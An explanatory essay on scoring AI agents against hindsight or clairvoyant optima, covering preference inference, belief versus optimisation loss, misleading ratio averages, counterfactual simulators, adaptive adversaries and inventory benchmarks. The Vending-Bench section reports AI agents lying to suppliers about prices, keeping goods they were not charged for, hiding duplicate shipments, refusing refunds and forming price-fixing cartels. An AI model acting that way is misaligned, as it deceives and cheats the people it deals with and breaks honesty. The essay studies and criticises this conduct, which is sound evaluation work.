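A judge who fails the test may not have predicted badly, because the assumption about preferences could be wrong. Some judges might, for example, treat repeat offenders more harshly for reasons unrelated to the risk. Passing the test doesn't prove that a judge predicted well either, since the 20% figure is a lower bound.

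The same test should be easier to run on an AI agent in a simulator. The evaluator knows everything the agent saw and can look up what would have happened after a different action, so the test only needs the assumption about preferences. Suppose the agent runs several branches of the shop, and orders extra stock at a branch where the stock would sell 45% of the time but not at one where it would sell 55% of the time. No fixed dislike of waste can explain this, so the agent must have the wrong beliefs or be choosing badly. But an agent that runs one shop and orders 20 units every day passes the test, because a dislike of waste would explain its orders.

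### What close calls reveal about preferences

In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) instead assume that the decision-maker's beliefs are right and work out its preferences. In one of their examples, an emergency doctor must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If the doctor treats patients with a probability of 30% but not those with a probability of 20%, c must be between 0.2 and 0.3.

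The observer learns this only from uncertain cases. If doctors always knew whether a patient was having a heart attack, all those who wanted to get it right would act alike, whatever their value of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method could then estimate c reliably. Without that uncertainty, a clairvoyant would also have no advantage over the doctor, so the EVPI would be zero.

The observer needs about ln(2/δ) / (dε) decisions to estimate c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where d measures how common cases near the threshold are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, d is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% probability.

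The method also works for some imperfect decision-makers. For example, the doctor may use only blood pressure and heart rate but make the best possible use of them. If the observer knows which measurements the doctor uses, the problem is about as easy as before. If the observer must also infer which ones the doctor uses, then under a further technical condition, halving the error takes roughly four times as many decisions. But if the observer assumes only that the doctor's choices are close to optimal, no amount of data will determine c exactly.

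The method can't separate preferences from mistaken beliefs, because it assumes that both the doctor and the observer know the true probabilities. At the shop's prices, an agent that cares only about profit stocks a unit if it has at least a 40% chance of selling. An agent that dislikes each unsold unit as much as losing another 3 requires about 54%. An agent that cares only about profit but underestimates every chance by 14 percentage points has the same threshold. Someone who watched either agent stock many products with different odds could find the threshold, but could work out how much the agent dislikes waste only by assuming that its beliefs are correct.

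### Telling the days apart

In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) divide a loss into a belief part and an optimisation part without asking anyone for their beliefs. They developed the method for experiments in which people make decisions from charts. The evaluator must know the scoring rule and how the data are generated, and have a record of which action went with which outcome.

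The main step is to recalibrate the agent's actions. For each action, the evaluator collects the occasions on which the agent took it and finds the action that would have been best on average across those occasions. The score the agent would have received with these substitutions is the recalibrated score, which shows how much information its choices contained. Belief loss is the best possible score minus the recalibrated score, and optimisation loss is the recalibrated score minus the actual score.

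Suppose the shop agent has a free and reliable calendar of the fair. It can then score at most 240 a day, by ordering 20 units on quiet days and 60 on fair days.

| What the agent orders | Actual score | Recalibrated score | Belief loss | Optimisation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 on quiet days, 40 on fair days | 180 | 240 | 0 | 60 |
| 20 every day | 120 | 160 | 80 | 40 |
| 60 on quiet days, 20 on fair days | 40 | 240 | 0 | 200 |

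The agent that orders 60 on quiet days and 20 on fair days has probably read the calendar backwards, which is a forecasting error. The method counts its whole loss as optimisation loss, because its orders still distinguish the two kinds of day. Conversely, an agent that reads the calendar correctly but never acts on it orders 20 every day, and the method counts 80 of its loss as belief loss. Wu and colleagues' belief loss therefore measures whether an agent's actions distinguish between situations, not whether its beliefs are right.

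Wu and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment on a fantasy sports game. Participants looked at charts of predicted scores, decided whether to pay for a new player, and estimated the probability that the team would score higher with that player than without. The decisions implied by these estimates scored worse than the participants' actual decisions, but recalibrating the estimates improved the implied decisions considerably. The participants had apparently understood much of what the charts showed but had trouble expressing it as a probability. An evaluator who took such estimates at face value would overstate forecasting error.

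In another experiment, participants used charts of bus arrival times to decide when to leave for the stop. The original researchers reported that, with one type of chart, more than 95% of decisions would earn over 80% of the optimal reward. Wu and colleagues calculate that a rational traveller who never looked at a chart would earn an average of 90% to 96% of the optimal reward, depending on the scenario. A high fraction of the optimum may therefore be weak evidence that a decision-maker used the information it had.

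The method works poorly when there are few possible actions, because people with different beliefs often choose the same one. Wu and colleagues suggest offering a finer range of actions or asking for beliefs directly. In the original shop, which has no calendar, every morning looks the same to the agent, so recalibration just replaces its daily order of 20 with 60. The method then counts the full 40 as optimisation loss, whether the agent has the wrong beliefs, dislikes waste or miscalculates.

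## Cases in which the hindsight optimum misranks agents

An evaluator may only need to know which of two agents is better, not why either falls short. Using the hindsight optimum as the benchmark often doesn't change that ranking. If uncertainty is exogenous and both agents face the same days, the optimum for each day is the same for both. Average regret is then a constant minus average reward, so both measures rank the agents the same way. In the original shop, average regret is 128 when ordering 60 units and 140 when ordering 48, so ordering 60 earns 12 more in average profit.

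Subtracting each day's optimum can even help when agents run on different days, because it removes some of the luck. The daily profit from ordering 60 units has a standard deviation of 200, but the daily regret has one of only 89, since both the profit and the optimum are higher on busy days. The evaluator therefore needs only about a fifth as many days to measure this agent with the same precision. For an agent that orders 20 units, the subtraction adds noise. That agent earns exactly 120 every day, so its profit doesn't vary, but its regret has a standard deviation of 187.

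Rankings go wrong when evaluators divide each agent's score by the optimum or compare its actions with the optimal ones, when the environment reacts to the agent, or when the score leaves out something the evaluator cares about.

### Averages of ratios

Suppose two tasks have hindsight optima of 10 and 100. One agent earns 9 and 40, which is 90% and 40% of the optima, for an average of 65%. Another earns 3 and 60, or 30% and 60%, for an average of 45%. The second agent ranks lower even though it earned more in total, 63 compared with 49, because dividing by each task's optimum makes a unit of reward on the small task count ten times as much as a unit on the large one.

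The same thing can happen within a single task if the evaluator calculates a ratio for each day and averages them. In the original shop, this reverses the ranking completely.

| Daily order | Expected profit | Expected profit as a share of the clairvoyant's | Average of the daily ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 120 | 42% | 64% |
| 48 units | 148 | 51% | 37% |
| 60 units | 160 | 56% | 25% |

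Half of all days are quiet. On those days the clairvoyant earns only 120, so the loss of 40 from ordering 60 units gives a ratio of −33%. On a day with demand of 100, ordering 60 units earns 240 more than ordering 20, but this raises the ratio by only 40 percentage points. An agent trained to maximise the average ratio would therefore learn to order 20 units, which earns a quarter less than the best order.

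The remedy is to divide each agent's total reward by the total optimum. On the two tasks, the first agent then scores 49/110, or 45%, and the second scores 63/110, or 57%.

Averaging ratios can still make sense if the tasks have different units, such as dollars and minutes, or if the evaluator wants every task to count equally. The evaluator is then choosing weights, and the results hold only for those weights. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) averages a normalised reward over 1,320 inventory problems with different demand patterns and costs. A standard ordering formula averages 0.445, the language model Gemini 3 Flash alone 0.494, and Gemini 3 Flash with the formula's recommendation 0.538. The combination has the highest average, but these averages alone don't show which method would make the most money in total.

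### Luck that nobody specified

Suppose an agent may play one of two slot machines in each round, and each machine pays 1 with probability 0.5. No strategy without foresight can average more than 0.5 per round. A clairvoyant plays a machine that is about to pay, if there is one. It averages 0.5 if the machines always pay together, 0.75 if they pay independently, and 1 if exactly one of them pays in every round.

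The agent sees only the machine it plays, so neither it nor an evaluator who reads its records can tell which of these worlds it is in. Yet its average regret across the worlds is 0, 0.25 or 0.5, respectively. Regret in a single round varies even more. If the agent plays the left machine and gets nothing, the right machine would certainly have failed too, might have paid, or would certainly have paid, depending on the world.

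Programmers often decide by accident how the machines' payoffs are related. One simulator might draw a single random number per round and use it for whichever machine the agent plays, so that the machines would pay out in the same rounds. Another might draw a separate number for each machine. A third might pay on the left machine when the number is below one half and on the right machine otherwise. All three model each machine's odds correctly, but anyone who replays a run with the same random seed and a different action is relying on one of these relationships.

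This choice shifts every agent's regret equally, so it can't change a ranking by average regret on one task, but it can change a ranking by average ratio. Suppose a second task has a fixed optimum of 1. Agent A earns 0.5 on the machines and 0.4 on the second task. Agent B earns 0.2 on the machines, because it plays them in only 40% of rounds, and 0.8 on the second task.

| How the machines' luck is related | Clairvoyant's average on the machines | Agent A's average ratio | Agent B's average ratio |
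|---|---|---|---|
| They always pay together | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Independent | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Exactly one pays | 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Medical researchers face a serious version of this problem. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) presents a method to help doctors review a treatment policy learned by a computer. The method picks out the patients for whom the policy would probably have led to a very different outcome. It needs a structural causal model to say what would have happened to a particular patient, because the probability of each outcome under each treatment is not enough. Such a model gives the outcome as a fixed function of the patient's state, the treatment and a hidden random draw, and many different models of this kind fit the same probabilities.

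In one of their examples, a treatment leads to outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. An alternative treatment would lead to them with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A simulator can choose an outcome by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths are these probabilities and drawing a random number. Suppose the patient had outcome 2. Whether the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 2, 4, 3, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative treatment, the same number gives outcome 3 with the first order and outcome 4 with the second. If outcome 3 were recovery and outcome 4 death, the order of the segments would determine whether this patient would have survived under the alternative.

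No data can distinguish the two orders, because both imply the same frequencies under every treatment. Oberst and Sontag also show that the choice of order doesn't affect the average difference between two policies over all patients, only how that difference is divided among individual patients. The order can change a clairvoyant bound, however, because the clairvoyant chooses the best action separately for each random draw.

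Some models are more plausible than others. In the example, outcome 3 is a strange answer because the alternative treatment makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability, under which the outcome changes to another only if the alternative treatment makes that other outcome more likely relative to the one that occurred. They propose the Gumbel-max model, which meets this condition. It adds an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each outcome's probability, and the outcome with the largest sum occurs. To find out what would have happened under the alternative treatment, one keeps the random numbers and changes the probabilities. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) treats this model as one of many possible couplings, or ways to link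 the outcomes of different actions without changing the probabilities of any of them.

The choice also affects the search for the best actions for one recorded history. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a method that looks for the best sequence of actions that differs from the recorded one in at most a set number of places. The method uses the Gumbel-max model, and the paper notes that counterfactual stability can fail if the simulator uses segments instead.

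Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the range of answers over all the models that fit. In a three-state example, they ask where an agent would have gone next from a different state, which ordinarily leads to one destination 40% of the time and to another 60% of the time. Without further assumptions, each destination's probability could be anything from 0% to 100%. The Gumbel-max model gives 35% and 65%. Lally and colleagues consider the 65% unreasonable, because the agent could have reached that destination in the actual episode and did not, and this failure to reach it should not make it more likely. If they rule out such increases and require counterfactual stability, the probabilities narrow to exactly 40% and 60%. When a range of probabilities remains, they choose the policy that does best in the worst case.

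The later paper *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also allows for errors in the estimated probabilities. Its method looks for the smallest set of changed actions that would have led to a good enough result under every model and every set of probabilities that the data support. This rightly makes a claim such as "a different dose on the third day would have been enough" much harder to establish. The ranges still depend on assumptions that nobody can test with data.

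The simplest safeguard for a benchmark is to publish how the simulator's random draws carry over from one action to another, and not to compare scores from versions that handle this differently. In some tasks, such as assigning jobs to servers, there is only one way for the draws to carry over, because the same jobs arrive whatever the agent does. A penalty for foresight also removes the problem on the slot machines. If the evaluator sets the penalty to the chosen machine's payout minus 0.5, the clairvoyant's score after the penalty is 0.5 in all three worlds.

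### Customers and rivals who react

If an agent's actions changed the recorded history, that history is a poor guide to what would have happened had the agent acted differently. Suppose a shop can charge 10 or 13 for a product and buys each unit for 4 after a customer asks for it. 60 customers come on the first day and on any day after the shop charged 10, but only 20 come on a day after it charged 13. Over ten days, one agent always charges 10 and another always charges 13.

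| Price | Profit over ten days | Regret with recorded customers | Regret with customers who react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 0 |
| 13 | 2,160 | 0 | 1,440 |

The agent that charges 10 has a record of 60 customers every day. If an evaluator replays this record with a price of 13, the shop appears to earn 5,400, so the agent's regret is 1,800. The agent that charges 13 has driven most customers away, and its record shows only 20 a day after the first day. Charging 13 is the best it could do with the customers in that record, so its regret is zero. An evaluator who ranks the agents by regret would therefore prefer the one that charges 13, although it earned 40% less.

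*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) identified a flaw in the standard definition of regret. In its setting, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and suffers a loss set by an adversary, which can be anything that reacts to the agent's past actions. Standard regret compares the agent's total loss with the loss from another sequence of actions, but calculates both as if the adversary were reacting to the original sequence. This assumes the agent could have played the other sequence without the adversary reacting to it, which is impossible. An agent can also lower its standard regret without doing well, by finding an action that leads the adversary to make every alternative equally bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also finds that standard regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts.

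Arora and colleagues instead propose policy regret, which is the agent's loss minus the loss it would have had if it had played the alternative sequence from the start and the adversary had reacted to that. The last column of the table shows policy regret, converted from losses to profits, with the two fixed prices as the alternatives. Policy regret also depends on which alternatives are allowed. If the agent may change its price, it does best to charge 10 for nine days and 13 on the last day, which earns 3,780. The agent that always charges 10 then has a policy regret of 180.

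Arora and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can keep policy regret small against every adversary. In their proof, the agent's first action determines all of its later losses. If that action is the wrong one, the agent loses 1 in every later round whatever it does. Its standard regret is zero, because no later change would have helped, but its policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

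The agent can do better if the adversary remembers only the last few rounds. It then repeats each action for a block of rounds longer than the adversary's memory and judges the action by its average loss over the block. After the first few rounds of a block, the adversary reacts as if the agent had always played that action. For an agent with a fixed list of options, this keeps policy regret to the order of T^(2/3) over T rounds, while standard algorithms keep standard regret to the order of T^(1/2). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, these bounds are 10,000 and 1,000. The bound on policy regret is larger because the agent has to wait to see how the adversary reacts.

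Some benchmarks for AI agents already include such reactions. In one setting of *gym-invmgmt* (Barati and Hu, 2026), running out of stock cuts customers' goodwill by 10% per period and good service restores it by only 1% per period, so it takes about 11 good periods to make up for one bad one. The benchmark includes an oracle that knows future demand, but Barati and Hu do not treat its result as a certified optimum when goodwill affects demand, so an agent might beat it.

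An evaluator with a simulator of the customers or rivals can rerun the task from the beginning with the alternative policy and let them react. Without a simulator, as in a negotiation with a person, it is safer to run both agents against new counterparts of the same kind and compare their average rewards, which requires no bound.

### Paying to find out

A clairvoyant never needs to look anything up, so its behaviour is a bad model for an agent that does. Suppose a coding agent has written a change that works with probability 0.9. Deploying the change gains 10 points if it works and loses 50 if it doesn't. The agent can also discard the change for 0 points, or first run a test that shows whether it works, which loses 1 point.

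If 90% of changes work, deploying a working change gains 10, deploying a broken one loses 50, and testing a change loses 1, then an agent that deploys without testing averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. An agent that tests every change and deploys only the working ones averages 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. The clairvoyant deploys only the working changes without testing any, and averages 0.9 × 10 = 9.

| | Average reward | Average regret | Share of runs that match the hindsight optimum | Share of first actions that match the clairvoyant's |
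|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first | 8 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Deploys at once | 4 | 5 | 90% | 90% |

Average regret ranks the two agents correctly. But an evaluator who counts the runs in which an agent did as well as possible, or compares its actions with the clairvoyant's, would rank the reckless agent far above the careful one. The careful agent falls short of the clairvoyant's score by 1 in every run, because a clairvoyant never needs the test. Other precautions can also be unnecessary in hindsight, such as a backup when nothing fails or a clarifying question when the agent's first guess about the user's wishes would have been right.

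A developer who trains an agent by rewarding it for copying the clairvoyant teaches it not to test. The clairvoyant also discards the changes that don't work, but the agent can't copy this because it can't tell which ones they are. It will probably learn to deploy every change, since the clairvoyant deploys nine out of ten.

One remedy is to compare each action with what the best policy without foresight would have done. Another is to penalize the clairvoyant for using its foresight. With the ideal penalty, the clairvoyant ends up with 4 if it deploys at once, whether or not the change works, and 8 if it tests first. It then tests as well, and its actions become a sensible standard for the agent's.

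### Rules that the score leaves out

Suppose a shopkeeper can get a rebate of 30 a day by telling the supplier about a cheaper offer that doesn't exist. One agent orders the best quantity, 60 units, and doesn't lie, so it averages 160. Another orders 48 units and lies, so it averages 148 + 30 = 178. A clairvoyant that cares only about profit lies too and averages 318. The honest agent falls 158 short of this bound and the dishonest one 140. The honest agent is the better planner, but it ranks lower because its shortfall includes 30 that it could have earned only by lying.

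If the clairvoyant is not allowed to lie, its average profit falls to 288. The honest agent then earns 128 less than the clairvoyant, entirely because it lacks foresight. The evaluator should report the other agent's lies separately and exclude the rebate from its profit, which leaves that agent 140 below the clairvoyant.

When agents must obey a limit on risk, the hindsight optimum can misrank them even if the clairvoyant obeys the same limit. Suppose the shop's owner forbids a loss on any day. An order of 60 units loses 40 on quiet days, so the agent may order at most 50, which breaks even on quiet days and averages 150. An agent that ignores the rule averages 160. The clairvoyant never loses money anyway, so its average stays at 288. The obedient agent therefore appears to be 10 worse than the disobedient one, and only a same-information optimum that follows the rule would show that 150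 is the best possible result.

Benchmarks that score AI agents only on profit have produced real examples of misranking. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email, setting prices and handling complaints. Its instructions state that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong strategy could earn about $63,000. This estimate is not a clairvoyant bound, but it has the same weakness, because any profit an agent gives up by being honest counts as a shortfall.

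Some of the agents lie. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. In other runs, GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs count a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up.

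Other agents collude. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in a version of the benchmark with several agents at the same location, and that the price of bottled water rose to $3. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games in that version. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 fixed prices in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 for Claude Opus 4.8.

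How much these agents gained is much less clear. The invented soda price plainly saved money, but comparing different models doesn't isolate the effect of lying. The table shows each model's average final balance across runs in which it operated its business alone.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
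| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined cartels when it had rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

The model that never lied earned the most, so a high score doesn't require dishonesty. These balances come from runs without rivals, so Opus 5.5's refusal to collude can't explain why it earned less than Opus 5. For the same reason, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* is wrong to attribute the $11,182 partly to broken agreements with rival agents.

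Claude Opus 4.8 also behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* gives another possible reason for the lower earnings: at its highest effort setting, the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens as its predecessor, so it had to compress its memory of the run more than twice as often. To measure how much honesty reduces earnings, an evaluator would need to run the same model with and without a rule against lying, or change the simulated suppliers so that lies no longer work.

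Andon Labs did not count lying as an error when it scored the agents. An evaluator who splits the shortfall of the agents that lied into forecasting, policy and objective error will therefore not detect the lying, except perhaps as a smaller shortfall. This makes the company's practice of reporting conduct alongside the balance more informative than any bound on profit.

Andon Labs have since written some limits into the task. In their *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents think up and run real businesses and compete for profit. The rules forbid cold outreach and require easy refunds, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Three models started five businesses each, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. A model that never opened a business would have beaten all three on profit, so the profit score still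 left something out.

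## Benchmarks scored against hindsight or privileged references

Inventory control suits hindsight scoring because demand is usually exogenous. InventoryBench, by Baek and colleagues, is the most informative example so far because several groups have run language models, ordering rules and combinations of the two on the same 1,320 problems.

### A generous denominator

Each problem follows one product for about 50 weeks. Demand comes from the fashion retailer H&M's sales records in 600 problems and from artificial patterns, such as trends and sudden shifts, in the other 720. The agent starts with no stock and is given five past demand figures, plus a description if the product is real. It earns a fixed profit on each unit sold and pays a holding cost for each unit left at the end of a week. Orders arrive immediately in a third of the problems and after four weeks in another third. In the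 rest, an order takes one, two or three weeks or never arrives.

The score is the agent's total profit divided by what it would earn by selling to every customer and never holding any stock. A negative total counts as zero. Baek and colleagues call this denominator "very optimistic", partly because if orders take four weeks to arrive, even an agent with perfect forecasts can't serve the customers who come in the first four.

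In *SabreAgent*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated what a clairvoyant could earn if it knew all demand and the fate of every order but could not speed up deliveries. The table compares this ceiling with the four methods that Baek and colleagues tested, using the language model Gemini 3 Flash. Liu and colleagues recalculated the scores by delivery type, which combine real and artificial products.

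| Who decides the order | Arrives at once | Takes four weeks | Uncertain or lost | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering rule alone | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.445 |
| Gemini alone | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.494 |
| Rule, using Gemini's estimates | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.501 |
| Gemini, after seeing the rule's advice | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.538 |
| Clairvoyant with the same deliveries | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.866 |

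The best of the four methods falls 0.462 short of a perfect score. Even a clairvoyant would fall 0.134 short. Liu and colleagues' own policy, SabreAgent, scores 0.631 without foresight, which is 0.093 above the best of the four, so about that much of the gap looks avoidable. The remaining 0.235 could be due to bad luck, bad decisions or both.

The denominator also distorts comparisons between types of problem. Gemini with the rule's advice scores 0.80 when orders arrive immediately and 0.38 when they may never arrive, but as a share of what a clairvoyant could earn, its result falls only from 80% to 56%.

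A classroom experiment by Baek and colleagues gives another estimate of the avoidable shortfall. On three H&M problems, the combination of model and rule averaged 0.482. Participants who saw its recommendation and reasoning and then placed the order themselves averaged 0.534. They could not see future demand, so at least 0.052 of the automated system's shortfall on these problems was avoidable.

### Swapping the forecaster and the decider

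The third method in the table is a partial swap test because it keeps the model's estimates of demand and delivery times but uses a rule to decide how much to order. The rule calculates a target stock level from the estimates and the costs, subtracts stock on hand or on the way, and caps the size of each order.

When deliveries are reliable, the swap raises the score from 0.78 to 0.82 if orders arrive at once and from 0.35 to 0.44 if they take four weeks. Gemini was apparently losing reward by turning reasonable estimates into poor orders, especially when it had to keep track of several orders in transit. When deliveries are unreliable, the swap lowers the score from 0.35 to 0.24 because the rule cannot allow for lost orders. These effects nearly cancel out in the overall averages, 0.494 and 0.501.

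The first and third methods use the same rule with different estimates. Replacing the rule's own statistics with Gemini's estimates raises its score from 0.445 to 0.501. When demand has no trend, however, the rule does better with its own estimates, because Gemini sometimes treats noise as a shift.

The test is partial because Gemini gave its estimates in separate runs, under different instructions, and may not act on the same estimates when it orders for itself. The rule is also not the best possible response to those estimates, so the change in score does not isolate policy error. No method in the comparison received the correct demand probabilities, which would have shown how much the model lost by forecasting badly.

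Baek and colleagues' clearest sign of policy error comes from a comparison that doesn't use the hindsight optimum. They varied the profit per unit relative to the holding cost so that, ignoring delivery delays, a sensible shop would aim to have enough stock 50%, 80% or 95% of the time. Gemini alone had stock left over in 74%, 75% and 76% of periods, while the rule's share rose from 47% to 60%. Delays prevent any policy from hitting the targets exactly, but an agent that weighed profit against holding cost should have changed its share by more than three percentage points.

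Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, extended the swap with a policy that estimates the probabilities of demand and delivery times and computes each order from them, with no calls to a language model. When they fed its estimates into the published ordering rule, the rule's score rose from 0.445 to 0.531. Replacing the rule with a computed decision raised the score to 0.611, and simulating further ahead raised it to 0.625. With the estimates replaced first, better estimates account for 0.086 of the gain and better decisions for 0.094. The split could differ if the decisions were replaced first, as it did for the shop agent that ordered 10 units.

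They also compared this policy with Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model than Gemini 3 Flash, on 60 randomly drawn problems. Opus saw the published rule's advice before each order and scored 0.560, while the computed policy scored 0.598. If scores vary as much as they did for Gemini, each average has a margin of error of about 0.08. The comparison is more precise because both played the same problems, but a lead of 0.038 is still only modest evidence that the policy is better.

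SabreAgent uses a language model only while its designers are building it. The model supplies a seasonal curve for each real product and proposes types of ordering rule. After that, SabreAgent runs the shop using ordinary statistics and simulation. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to these methods, which score 0.618 on their own in a slightly different test setup.

In one check, they picked a single target stock level for each problem after seeing its demand and never changed it. This scored 0.589, more than any of the ten methods then on the leaderboard. Beating agents that used a language model every week therefore took only one number chosen in hindsight, not detailed foresight. In another check, they gave a simple form of their ordering rule the exact future demand, and it matched the clairvoyant in every group of problems with fixed delivery times. In those groups, the rule's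 arithmetic doesn't lower the score once demand is known, though that doesn't prove the rule handles uncertain demand well.

### Distance from the best order in hindsight

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports an agent's costs and also compares its individual orders with the best ones in hindsight. In one task, the agent restocks a product while both demand and delivery times are uncertain. After the run, the evaluator uses the actual demand and deliveries to calculate how large each order should have been. The agent's score is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between its orders and those amounts, so lower is better.

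GPT-4.1 scored 467 and Qwen-2.5-72B scored 608, although both ran out of stock about a quarter of the time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the distance tells models apart better than results do. But the costs separate these two models even more clearly, at 332 per period for GPT-4.1 and 649 for Qwen. (All five models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores themselves say little about current agents.)

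Squared distance from the hindsight optimum is also biased, because among constant orders it favors the clairvoyant's average order, whatever the costs. In the original shop, the clairvoyant orders 20, 60 or 100 units to match demand. An agent that orders 60 every day differs from the clairvoyant by a root mean square of 33.5 units, while one that orders the mean, 48, differs by 31.2. The second agent scores better but earns 148 instead of 160.

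Another AIM-Bench task treats ordering near the mean as a human-like bias, so an agent could do well on one of the benchmark's measures by doing what another counts as a mistake. The odds are known in that task, so Zhao and colleagues can compare orders with the best one possible without foresight. They define an anchoring factor that is 0 for an agent that places the best order and 1 for an agent that orders the mean. GPT-4o scored 1 under one wording of the task and 0.925 under another, and GPT-4.1 scored about 0.4.

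Something like this may have happened with DeepSeek-V3. Zhao and colleagues describe it as less biased than Qwen and closer to the optimal orders, yet it ran out of stock in 54% of periods and its average cost was 794, compared with 649 for Qwen.

The formula for the best order is also questionable as printed. Let h be the cost of holding a unit for a day and b the cost of making a customer wait a day. Under the formula, each delivery covers only the first h/(h + b) of the time until the next delivery. If h is 1, b is 9 and the next delivery is ten days away, that is about one day. But for a unit needed on day five, holding it costs 5, while making the customer wait for the next delivery costs 45. Holding costs less until about day nine, so the delivery should cover a share of b/(h + b). This may be only a misprint, but if the code uses the same formula, the benchmark's reference is not the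 hindsight optimum.

### A store manager who can read hidden fields

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has agents run a simulated supermarket for 180 days, starting with 30,000 in cash and paying 600 a day in rent. They choose suppliers, prices, orders and which 40 products to put on the shelves. The benchmark's privileged reference, which it calls an oracle, is a fixed set of rules with access to each supplier's true quality and the effect of each news story on demand and costs, both of which are hidden from the agents. The oracle has no information about future sales.

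The oracle finished with a net worth of 131,510. GPT-5.5 finished with 24,351, the highest of the seven language models but less than it started with. Only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept their stores open for all 180 days. These results come from each model's best run, chosen mainly by how long the store survived, in a single version of the simulator.

The difference of 107,159 does not measure the agents' shortfall against an upper bound or what they could have avoided. Zhang and colleagues state that the oracle is not optimal, so a good agent could beat it. They chose the size of its orders relative to expected sales by trying several values in the same environment. The oracle also has no memory limit and never has to format a request correctly. Deb and Krishnan criticise privileged references for similar reasons.

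Some of the oracle's advantages don't depend on hidden information, though, and an agent could have copied them. The oracle sets prices from past sales and costs, which the agents can also see. On average, its prices were within 2% of the most profitable level estimated from those records, while GPT-5.5's were 18% away. It also changed the price or stock of 38 products a day, compared with at most eight for any of the selected model runs.

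The choice of supplier is harder to judge. Across all language-model runs, agents chose the cheapest supplier for 55.6% of order lines and the best for 21.5%. They couldn't see quality directly, but they could look up how often customers returned each supplier's goods. Never looking was an avoidable error, but an agent that looked early, before many customers had returned anything, might have had no good evidence.

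To separate these cases, the evaluator could rerun the oracle's rules with return rates and customer ratings in place of true quality, and without the hidden effects of the news. If the rules still made more profit than an agent, the difference would be a shortfall the agent could have avoided. The drop in the rules' own profit would measure how much the hidden fields had contributed.

### What a planner gains from knowing the demand model

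Barati and Hu ran a comparison of this type in gym-invmgmt, their supply-chain benchmark. Several of its methods come in two versions. One estimates future demand from past sales, and the other also receives the simulator's demand model, which specifies how average demand will change but not the random variation around it. The clearest results come from a planner that simulates many possible futures and re-plans every period. The table shows this planner's profit as a share of the benchmark's clairvoyant reference, averaged over scenarios.

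| Demand | Planner with past sales only | Planner with the demand model |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 92% | 97% |
| Changing, but unaffected by service | 61% | 99% |
| Falls when the shop runs out of stock | 58% | 89% |

In the second row, a planner that knows how average demand will move, but not the random variation around it, still gets 99% of the clairvoyant's profit. Not knowing the random variation therefore costs at most about 1% of that profit, and nearly all of the other planner's shortfall comes from not knowing how average demand would move. Some of that movement was predictable from earlier sales, but some, such as a sudden shock, probably was not. The percentages don't show how much was predictable, so a score of 61% could reflect either excellent or mediocre forecasting.

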